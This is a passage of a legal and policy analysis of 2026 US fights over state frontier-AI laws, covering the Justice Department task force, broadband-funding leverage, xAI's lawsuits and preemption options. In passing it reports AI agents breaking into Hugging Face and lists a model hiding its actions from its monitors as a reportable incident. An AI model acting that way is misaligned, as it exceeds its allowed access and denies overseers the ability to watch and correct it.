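The Attorney General created the Task Force by memo on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline. The memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), makes the Attorney General or a designee the chair and draws members from the department's leadership offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. The Task Force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

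This part of the order needs no special statute, because the Attorney General already conducts the federal government's lawsuits. Finding a case the Task Force can win is harder, because a conflict with the president's policy is not enough to invalidate a state law, and few federal regulations deal with AI models. The commerce clause argument has been much harder to make since the Supreme Court upheld California's pork rule. The argument is also awkward for the executive branch, because the commerce power belongs to Congress, and the Senate had refused to use it to suspend state AI laws.

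### The Commerce Department's list

The Commerce Department's list of state laws it considers onerous has no legal effect by itself, and states can go on enforcing the laws on it. But the order's broadband penalty applies only to states on the list, and the FCC's deadline runs from the day the list is published. If Commerce never published it, neither provision has been triggered.

Sources disagree on whether Commerce published the list of state AI laws that Trump told it to draw up. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* gives a publication date of March 11, 2026, and names Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 among the laws listed. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), written about six weeks later, says only that the list "was due" on March 11, which suggests that Commerce missed the deadline. In June, the Associated Press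 described Trump's instruction without mentioning a result. A wiki entry is weak evidence for an official document, and the claim that Commerce condemned SB 53 needs confirmation from the department's own text.

SB 53 would have been a plausible law for Commerce to include. Trump told the department to include, at a minimum, laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The state frontier laws mostly compel disclosure and do not dictate what a model answers. New York and Illinois could expect their laws to be treated the same way as California's.

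Under the order, the Task Force may, "if appropriate," challenge laws that Commerce lists, and it can also act without a referral. The Justice Department could therefore move against Colorado in April whether or not a list existed. Baker Botts had expected Commerce to identify laws first and then refer them to the Task Force.

### Broadband money as leverage

In 2021 Congress set aside $42.45 billion for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays for high-speed networks in places that lack them. The Trump administration changed the program's rules in 2025 to make construction cheaper, leaving "non-deployment funds" that states had hoped to spend on other things. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with listed AI laws ineligible for those funds, to the extent that federal law allows.

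The broadband program originally allotted about $1.9 billion to California, $1 billion to Illinois and $0.7 billion to New York, and states could lose only the part left after construction. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress had coerced the states by threatening all of their Medicaid funding, which made up more than a tenth of a typical state's budget. California's whole broadband allotment is less than 1 percent of the state's annual spending, so a claim of coercion would probably fail.

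The states' better objection is that Congress never authorized this condition. The broadband statute does not mention AI regulation, and the Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to be clear when a state accepts the money. States joined the program years before Trump signed the order. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 was also tied to new broadband money, so Commerce would be imposing something very close to it by notice.

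To supply the missing connection, the order requires the notice to explain how a fragmented set of AI laws threatens broadband networks and the applications that depend on them. This explanation seems weak for the frontier laws, because publishing a safety framework on a developer's website does not make it harder to build broadband networks in rural Illinois.

Trump also told every agency with discretionary grants to consider asking states for a binding promise not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money, though the laws could stay on the books. As of June 14, 2026, the White House had given no sign that it had withheld money from any state or sued over a state's AI law, according to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). The claim about suing is accurate only if it excludes joining a lawsuit that someone else filed.

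### The FCC and the FTC

The part of the order that overlaps most with the state frontier laws directs the FCC to consider a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws. Reporting and disclosure are most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws require.

The order cites no statute that lets the FCC do this, and the commission regulates communications by wire and radio, not the development of software. An agency that cannot regulate a subject generally cannot stop states from regulating it. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied that principle to the FCC. The commission had given up its power to impose net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favoring some websites over others, and the court refused to let it bar states from passing their own.

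Even a valid FCC standard might not override state laws. If the commission required one report a year on catastrophic risk and Illinois required four, a company could comply with both. The extra reports would conflict with the federal standard only if the FCC set a maximum and successfully defended its authority to do so. A strict FCC standard might have the opposite effect from the one Trump wants, because state laws allow officials to designate a federal standard as a substitute for state requirements, and those officials could then enforce it.

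The FTC has authority over deceptive business practices, and Trump wants it to argue that a state law requiring a model to change a truthful answer forces the developer to deceive its customers. If that were right, nobody could obey both the state law and the federal ban on deception, and the federal ban would override the state law. The argument depends on what counts as a truthful output. A model's ranking of job applicants is a prediction, and a developer that adjusts it to remove a bias has not obviously lied to anyone. The federal statute also contains no clause that displaces state law, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. An FTC policy statement would therefore influence judges only as far as its reasoning persuaded them. It would hardly affect the state frontier laws, which require companies to be honest about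 risk but do not otherwise prescribe what a model may say.

### Three lawsuits by xAI

| | *xAI v. Weiser* | *xAI v. Bonta* | *xAI v. Ellison* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205), on bias in important decisions | California's AB 2013, on training data | Minnesota's HF 1606, on fake nude images |
| Filed | April 9, 2026 | December 29, 2025 | Late July 2026 |
| Main claims | Free speech, commerce clause, vagueness, equal protection | Free speech, taking of property | Free speech |
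| Result so far | Enforcement halted by agreement before a ruling on an injunction | Trial judge refused an injunction on March 4, 2026 | Trial judge refused an injunction on September 4, 2026; appeals court granted one on October 2 |
| Stage | Colorado has repealed the law | Ninth Circuit, with no decision by November 28, 2026 | Eighth Circuit, with the law on hold during the appeal |

The main question in each case was whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the lawsuit continues. xAI had to show that it would probably win its case and would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. Florida must show the same in its suit against OpenAI. A judge who denies a preliminary injunction has not made a final decision that the law is valid.

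### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers to disclose the risks of algorithmic discrimination and to use reasonable care to protect people from it. A violation could cost $20,000. Polis voiced reservations about a patchwork of state rules when he signed the act, and the legislature later postponed it to June 30, 2026.

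xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes good use of these doubts. It quotes the man xAI was suing, Attorney General Philip Weiser, who had called the law "really problematic" the year before. Most of the introduction argues that Colorado would force xAI to make its Grok model promote the state's views, in violation of the First Amendment.

In its complaint, xAI also claimed that the act violated the commerce clause. The act protected any "Colorado resident", wherever that person was, and xAI argued that it therefore applied to AI systems nationwide. xAI has its headquarters in Palo Alto and no offices in Colorado. It argued that Colorado was directly regulating development and deployment "entirely outside Colorado", and that the act also failed Pike balancing.

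If a woman in Denver applied for a loan from a Houston bank that used Grok to assess her, the Colorado act would apply on xAI's reading, even though xAI built the model in California and the bank made its decision in Texas. This resembles the Minnesota drug price law, which penalized sales between companies in other states if the drugs later reached a Minnesotan. But xAI's position was weaker than the drug makers'. xAI stated in its complaint that it does business in Colorado and that Grok has many registered users there, so a judge could have upheld the act for those users without deciding whether it could apply to the Houston bank.

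The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) identifies this as the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law. The department's complaint alleged that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorizing discrimination by race, sex and religion, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The complaint targeted an exception in the act's definition of discrimination that let companies treat groups differently to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The department did not take up the commerce claim.

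Another law firm, Jenner & Block, lists the commerce clause among xAI's four claims in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department left that claim to xAI, even though the administration had put interstate commerce first among its own grounds for suing. Part of the reason may be procedural, because a 1964 civil rights statute lets the Attorney General intervene in equal protection suits about race, sex or religion but gives no such right in commerce clause cases. The equal protection claim was probably also the stronger one after the pork decision. The department's equal protection argument is of little use against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because none of them sorts people by race or sex.

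The case stopped almost at once, after xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines because the legislature might replace the act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung then protected companies from penalties and investigation for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on the injunction. According to Law360's *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026), Weiser agreed not to enforce the act in the meantime.

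Colorado's legislators later repealed and replaced the act, but the administration kept using it as an example. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (July 13, 2026) described a federal proposal that specifically mentioned the Colorado act, by then "already repealed".

The parties put the case aside before the trial judge, Daniel Domenico, had ruled on an injunction, so xAI's commerce clause claim was left undecided. The repeal removed the law xAI wanted blocked, and courts do not usually decide whether a repealed law was constitutional. Opponents of state AI laws can fairly say that the suit helped them get what they wanted, but it set no precedent they can cite.

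### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI models. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models released since 2022. xAI sued in the federal trial court for central California three days before the law took effect. It asked the court to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013, but its motion did not cover SB 53, which took effect the same day as AB 2013.

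Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request, for reasons summarized in AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, since California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. He rejected its argument that publishing the summaries would destroy valuable trade secrets and so amount to taking its property without payment. xAI had described its secrets only in general terms and had not shown that it had unusual data sets or methods that a summary would expose. If the company later suffered a loss, it could sue for compensation.

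Bernal also found that the law would probably survive the First Amendment test for commercial speech, which is speech a business uses to sell something. Under that test, the state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly serve that interest without restricting or compelling much more speech than necessary. Political and artistic speech get far stronger protection, so the outcome depends largely on whether a summary of training data is a product label or a statement of opinion.

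xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Its opening brief called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Attorney General Rob Bonta answered in July that the summaries help customers choose between models and are "classic commercial speech", a phrase that MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes. xAI pressed the Ninth Circuit to reverse on November 18. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the court had not published a decision ten days later.

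This appeal matters more for SB 53 than the Colorado case does, because both California laws make developers publish information about their models. A win for xAI would set a binding First Amendment precedent in the state where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. A win for California would only partly help it defend SB 53. A claim that SB 53 takes developers' property would be even weaker than xAI's, because SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets. But SB 53 may be more vulnerable to a speech claim, because assessing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe involves judgment, while a list of data sources is factual. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld a block on a California rule that made online businesses report on how their services might harm children, partly because the reports required them to give opinions on a contested subject.

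### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's HF 1606 bars operators of websites and software from letting users alter a photo of an identifiable person to realistically show an intimate body part that the original didn't show. All but one of the 198 legislators who voted supported it. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue.

xAI filed its suit days before the ban took effect on August 1, arguing that it restricts free speech. In its emergency motion, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) records, the company asked the court to bar enforcement against xAI. Judge Donovan Frank denied a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. He did not decide the First Amendment question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). His main reason was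 that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed. If the company had truly feared irreparable harm, he wrote in a passage that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes, it "would have acted more quickly".

On August 18, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a brief from a government that has a stake in a case but is not a party to it. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that the department took no side on the injunction but argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law. A 2025 federal statute punishes people who publish such images and makes platforms remove them, while Minnesota also regulates the tools that produce them. Going further than a federal law does not by itself create a conflict, unless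 Congress meant the federal law to set an upper limit.

Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* reports that the department also warned the court that a patchwork of state AI rules could hold the industry back. That concern is close to the policy behind the dormant commerce clause, but it fits this law poorly. xAI told the appeals court that its image tool already has "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people, so it would struggle to argue that the law requires a different product from the one it sells elsewhere. Its stronger argument is that it could owe a large penalty whenever a user gets around those protections.

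On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the ban on hold while xAI appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. This was a defeat for the state, because the trial judge had twice refused to do the same. The order was a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is hard to tell what it means for other AI laws. Because the order is unexplained and the case is about free speech, it gives opponents of state AI laws no basis for connecting it to the same court's earlier decision to block Minnesota's drug price law for reaching outside the state.

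### Why the frontier laws make harder targets

A company that wants to challenge SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 would find little in these cases to help with a commerce clause argument. Colorado halted enforcement before a court ruled, Bernal's decision was based on property and speech, and Frank's was based on delay. The company would also have weaker reasons to sue than xAI had.

Most of the duties are light. A frontier developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing and following a document that it largely wrote before the law existed, whereas xAI said that Colorado's law would make it change what Grok tells people. Suing to avoid SB 53's requirements would save little money and would give customers a reason to ask what the company was hiding. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so a rival that challenged the law would have to argue that the burden was unbearable even though one of its closest competitors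 had accepted it.

The laws also have broad political support. ABC News reports that the Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, with votes from Trump's own party. Such support makes a lawsuit less attractive to a company that also wants a favorable statute from Congress, though it does not make a law constitutional, as Minnesota's near-unanimous vote shows. Few companies could bring a strong case, because the heavier frontier duties apply only to a handful of large developers. Colorado's act, by contrast, applied to employers, banks and hospitals that used AI.

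Courts may soon have to decide how far these reasons go, because the RAISE Act and most of SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, so a company that asked for an emergency order this December would already have waited longer than xAI did in Minnesota. But judges in New York and Illinois need not follow Frank, and the Eighth Circuit's order shows that delay does not always defeat a request. The Illinois audit does not begin until 2028, so a developer still has a year to challenge it without looking late.

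## Should there be one national standard?

The Constitution lets Congress regulate frontier models and, under current case law, probably lets the states do so too. This does not settle which government should write the rules, because a constitutional law from either can still be bad policy, and an act of Congress can leave people less safe than before.

### The smallest government that covers everyone affected

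A common principle in political theory is that each decision should belong to the smallest government that covers the people it affects. A town can choose its own street lights, because they affect hardly anyone outside it. It should not decide alone what goes into a river, because that affects the towns downstream. The economist Wallace Oates developed a version of this idea in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972).

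One state's rules for frontier models affect people in other states. When Illinois requires an audit, customers in Ohio may help pay for it. Ohioans also become safer if the auditor finds that a developer skipped a test for help with bioweapons and the developer then fixes the model. These effects across state lines favor a standard set by Congress, but they don't show that states regulate too much. States may regulate too little, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own rule.

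The more likely mistake depends on how a state's share of a rule's costs compares with its share of the benefits. If a state bears 12 percent of the costs and gets 12 percent of the benefits, its legislators will approve the same rules Congress would, even if they care only about their own residents. When the shares differ, their decisions can differ from those of Congress. The dollar amounts and cost shares in this example are invented, and the benefit shares roughly match population.

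| | Illinois considers rule A | California considers rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the country | $100 million | $100 million |
| Benefit to the country | $80 million | $150 million |
| Cost to the state | $2 million (2 percent) | $40 million (40 percent) |
| Benefit to the state | $3.2 million (4 percent) | $18 million (12 percent) |
| The state's decision | Pass it | Reject it |
| Result for the country | Loses $20 million | Misses a gain of $50 million |

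States are tempted to regulate too much when they have few developers and too little when they have many. This loosely fits what happened in California, where the governor vetoed SB 1047, and in Illinois, which enacted the audit requirement. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, so it is a poor example of a state imposing costs on unwilling outsiders.

### Four claims for a federal standard

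The best argument for a federal standard is federal expertise. Judging whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent takes specialists, and some of what they know is classified. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In June 2026 the federal government also used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from people who are not US citizens, which no state could have done.

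This is a good reason for federal officials to do the testing, but a weaker reason to stop California from requiring a published safety plan, which state officials can read without a security clearance. Federal testing also remained voluntary under the executive order that Trump issued that June.

The second claim is that companies would need only one set of tests and reports. This would save them little under the current state frontier laws, because most of the duties overlap. The claim is stronger for audits. Dougherty reports that Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, told Illinois legislators that without national standards, auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations." If New York and California later required audits by their own methods, a developer could have to pay for three audits. Congress could solve that problem by setting a federal auditing method,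 while still letting states require the audit.

Supporters of a federal standard, including Frazier and Thierer in their article for the R Street Institute, also say it would help small firms, which cannot spread legal costs over large sales. This argument is strong against state laws that cover every business using AI, but very weak against the frontier laws. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that most of the Illinois duties fall on developers above the revenue threshold, and a smaller company has to submit even the basic reports only if it has trained a frontier model. A start-up that builds a tutoring app on another company's model has no duties under the act, though it could pay slightly more for the model.

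The fourth claim is that everyone bound by a rule should have a vote on it, and Ohioans are represented in Congress but not in the Illinois legislature. This advantage of federal law is real, but it weakens if Congress sets a ceiling, which forbids states to require more than the federal rule does. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, and only five state senators voted against it. If a federal ceiling left out audits, representatives of other states would take away a protection that almost every Illinois legislator wanted for Illinois residents. Some people are outvoted either way, but unwanted audits would probably harm Ohioans less than losing audits would harm Illinoisans who want them.

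### How many of the 1,200 bills matter

Advocates of a single standard often point to the number of state bills. A Lawfare article, for example, cited about 1,000 pending AI bills, most of them in the states, in arguing that Congress should preempt a "patchwork of conflicting and costly" rules. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives the full count for 2025.

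| Category, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| AI-related bills introduced | 1,208 |
| AI-related bills enacted | 144 |
| Enacted laws on deepfakes | 67 |
| Enacted laws with duties for private companies | 28 |
| Enacted laws aimed at frontier developers (SB 53 and the RAISE Act) | 2 |

MultiState defines AI legislation very broadly. Its tracker, described in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), includes bills that set up study committees, pay for AI education, or deal with self-driving cars. It also includes bills that protect the industry, such as those creating a "right to compute".

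*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, gives a narrower count that leaves out bills mentioning AI only in passing. It found 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies. Six or seven of them (2.9 percent) dealt with frontier and foundation models. California, New York, Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois had such bills.

The highest serious estimate comes from *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills*, a LessWrong post by the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler. He found that roughly 40 percent of the bills weren't really about AI, and that about 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. He would be surprised if more than about 40 bills a year (about 3 percent of 1,208) mattered for frontier development, and most of those would never pass.

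The bills also come from both Democratic and Republican states. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) found that 42 percent of the 1,065 bills in its count were in states Trump won in 2024, and that those states had enacted more AI laws than the others.

The blogger stephenvantran (2026) puts the number of AI bills introduced in 2026 at 1,561 by March. This total matters for the future because companies have to pay people to read the bills, and a single new frontier law in a large state can change national practice. But a count of bills can't show that the rules conflict, and the three frontier laws do not contradict one another.

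### What breach and privacy laws suggest

States have regulated data for two decades without a general federal law. In 2003 California became the first state to require companies to tell people when a thief had obtained their personal data. Two years later the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals had bought records on about 145,000 people. It first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, the only people it was legally required to tell, and notified the others after officials in other states complained. Other legislatures then copied the California law, and in 2018 Alabama became the fiftieth state with a breach notification law.

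In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated that state disclosure laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 percent. Because states adopted the laws in different years, the researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Frontier AI laws will be much harder to study this way. If a developer follows the Illinois rule everywhere, the rule also affects Ohio, so researchers can't use Ohio as a comparison.

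Fifty state breach laws have not pushed Congress to pass a strong federal one. Companies adapted to the state laws, often by following the strictest deadline. This casts doubt on a popular prediction, made in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, that a patchwork of AI laws or a de facto national standard would eventually push the federal government to pass a strong law.

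Privacy law has gone less smoothly. California passed a general consumer privacy act in 2018, and about twenty states had one by the end of 2025. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that takes money from technology companies, estimated that fifty such laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years.

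That figure assumes that all fifty states have passed privacy laws, but fewer than half have. It also depends heavily on how much work a company must repeat for each new state. Most of the later laws follow Virginia's 2021 act rather than California's, so a company that complies with one has done much of the work for the next. The estimate counts costs but not the value of privacy. It is also of little use for judging the frontier laws, which cover only a handful of companies.

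The patchwork of privacy laws does make a national law harder to pass, which the trillion-dollar estimate doesn't account for. Once a large state has a law its leaders want to keep, its members of Congress have a reason to block a national one. In 2022 a federal privacy bill cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 but never became law, partly because California's leaders objected that it would override stronger protections in their state.

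### The case for leaving states free to act

The simplest argument for state authority is that Congress has not set standards itself. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor Pritzker said, "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation." The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied earlier technologies and found that Congress does not usually preempt state law without putting a federal rule in its place. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have been an exception.

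This argument supports state laws only until Congress acts, and some of their sponsors say so. "The states shouldn't be doing this," Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, told NBC News.

Rubenstein offers a more lasting reason to divide authority. A national policy needs agreement on its goals, and he thinks the country is far from reaching it. Until it does, divided authority keeps any one institution from controlling the outcome. This argument is persuasive for AI in hiring or lending, where people disagree about what fairness requires, but less so for frontier models, because most people want to prevent catastrophes. CSIS compared six state bills with the European Union's code of practice and voluntary industry frameworks, and found the same four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. That is enough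 agreement that Congress could write a national rule now.

Defenders also say that states can try out rules and correct them. The shutdown requirement was one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it, according to CSIS. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, New York's also removed theirs, and Illinois kept its own. So far, these experiments have shown which rules can pass a legislature, but not whether those rules make anyone safer. The Illinois audits will not begin to produce evidence on that until 2028.

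A single national regulator's mistake could also affect every state at once. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed a federal license for frontier models, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. The FAA has an excellent safety record, but it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Because China and the European Union had their own regulators, they could ground the plane before the FAA did.

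State governments are open to industry influence too. Virginia's privacy act began as a draft from Amazon, according to a 2021 Reuters investigation. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes OpenAI's lobbyists going from state to state in search of safety laws "that the industry can live with". But a company can weaken a federal ceiling by winning once, while weakening state rules requires it to win in every large state, because it will probably end up following the strictest one.

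Having several state regulators protects the public when one of them does too little, but it is a poor safeguard against excessive rules. If Illinois adopts a useless and expensive requirement, developers may follow it nationwide even if the other 49 legislatures decide against it.

### When a weak federal rule is worse than none

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling prevents them from requiring more. A weak floor does little direct harm, since the Illinois audit and the 72-hour deadline would continue to apply. But if Congress set a weak ceiling that required only a published safety framework and displaced the three state laws, developers could stop the audits and the state incident reports, and people in Ohio as well as Illinois would lose them. Because the strictest state already shapes national practice, a federal ceiling raises protection only where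 it is stricter than that state.

Mortgage lending shows a risk of overriding state law. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from many state laws against predatory loans. Lei Ding and colleagues later linked the exemption to a higher risk of default on some types of loan in states that had strong laws. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress narrowed the regulator's power to override state law. But the exemption was only one part of the problem, because lenders it didn't cover made many of the worst loans and state officials did not stop them.

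A ceiling can still be worth having if it comes with something states cannot provide. A federal agency with authority to test every frontier model before release might do more for safety than an audit that checks whether a company kept its own promises. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what Congress puts in the statute.

### What the parties want

Nearly everyone involved says they want a national standard. They disagree about what Congress must enact before the state laws give way.

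The White House has made preemption its priority, but it has been much clearer about the state laws it wants to remove than about the duties that would replace them. According to a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and in March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". An article in Just Security objects that "undue burden" has no established meaning in preemption law, so judges would have to decide which state laws survive.

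Other advocates favor temporary preemption. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to suspend certain state laws while it worked on a lasting framework. Once those laws are suspended, companies could have less reason to press for that framework. Andreessen Horowitz prefers a permanent division, in which Congress governs how companies build models and the states punish harmful uses.

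OpenAI has changed its position the most. In 2025 it asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*). By June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* called the states "valuable laboratories" and proposed building a federal law on what they had enacted. Lehane (2026) calls this "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Forkast reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company also backed new mandates in California and called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules.

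OpenAI still wants federal law to preempt state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks", according to passages from its June proposal quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Under the proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models but could not block their release.

Anthropic asks for more in return for preemption. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that a later federal standard could replace narrow state disclosure rules, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks that includes independent safety tests. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) adds that Anthropic's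 framework would eventually let the government block dangerous deployments. Anthropic also wants courts to read any preemption clause narrowly.

OpenAI and Anthropic already do most of what the state laws require, so a similar federal law would require them to change little and would also bind their rivals. That is a reason to examine the details of their proposals, but it doesn't make a common standard a bad idea.

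State officials mostly oppose broad preemption. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general has told Congress that it will fight any blanket ban on state AI laws, according to stephenvantran. Governors Newsom and Pritzker present their states' laws as a route to a national framework rather than a substitute for one. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a "blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders" and pointed to the lack of a federal framework. Pritzker wants Congress to pass something like the Illinois law. Supporting a national framework does not commit either governor to accept a federal ceiling on state rules, and California's refusal to give up its privacy act suggests that a ceiling set too low would meet resistance.

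### What pollsters have found

Americans strongly favor rules for AI. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while nine percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. The question did not distinguish between Congress and the states, so the results don't show which of them Americans want to write the rules.

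A November 2025 YouGov poll of voters for the Institute for Family Studies addressed the dispute more directly. In it, 57 percent opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and 19 percent supported it. The institute campaigns against such proposals. Both polls also predate the Illinois law and the break-in at Hugging Face. Voters who oppose a ban on state laws might still accept a strict federal law in place of state laws, which is closer to the choice Congress now faces.

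## How a federal statute could divide the work

A federal law on frontier models could replace the three state laws, add to them or leave them alone. The outcome may depend on a few words in the bill's preemption clause, which members of Congress have changed a great deal since 2025.

### The choices in drafting

Even if a statute does not expressly override state law, courts can infer preemption when the two conflict, as in the avocado example, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. They can also infer field preemption when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states.

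In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants. But it let California stop approving new plants until the country had a way to dispose of the waste, because the state's reason for waiting was economic.

If Congress created a federal license for frontier models without mentioning state law, a developer could argue that Congress had displaced all state regulation in the area. California could answer that Congress had only added a second safeguard to the state's own. A clause stating clearly whether state law still applies would avoid years of litigation.

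The breadth of an express preemption clause depends largely on its verb. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that a clause covering state laws "relating to" AI would override almost any law connected to AI. The federal spam law displaces only a state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email, which a judge can usually check by reading the state law. When the words are unclear, courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggested that this presumption might narrow a vague AI clause, but states should not count on it, because the Supreme Court said in 2016 that it does not apply the presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause.

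Congress must also choose between a floor, like the federal minimum wage, and a ceiling. Either can cover one subject, such as incident reports, or all of AI, and either can be permanent or end on a set date under a sunset clause.

### Ceilings with and without federal duties

The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have set a ceiling on state AI regulation without imposing federal safety duties on developers. The version the House passed in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing virtually any rule on AI for ten years, according to LawAI, the think tank where Bullock works. Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions that are not really about the budget out of such bills, so a committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband money. The law professor Gabriel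 Weil told Transformer, for *The moratorium fight continues*, that the new money was "a fig leaf". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) noted that the Senate version also dropped an exception for state laws that impose criminal liability.

Supporters later cut the term to five years and exempted "generally applicable" laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republicans were circulating similar language that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

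The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would set a different kind of ceiling. It would override state laws on building AI models and replace them with federal duties. The table compares four possible situations in 2028, using the draft's duties for the two right-hand columns.

| | No federal law | Ceiling with no federal duties | Ceiling with federal duties | Floor with federal duties |
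|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's safety framework | Three states require it | Voluntary | Federal law requires it | Federal and state laws require it |
| Model hides its actions from its monitors | Report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours | Voluntary | Report to a federal office within 15 days | Both reports |
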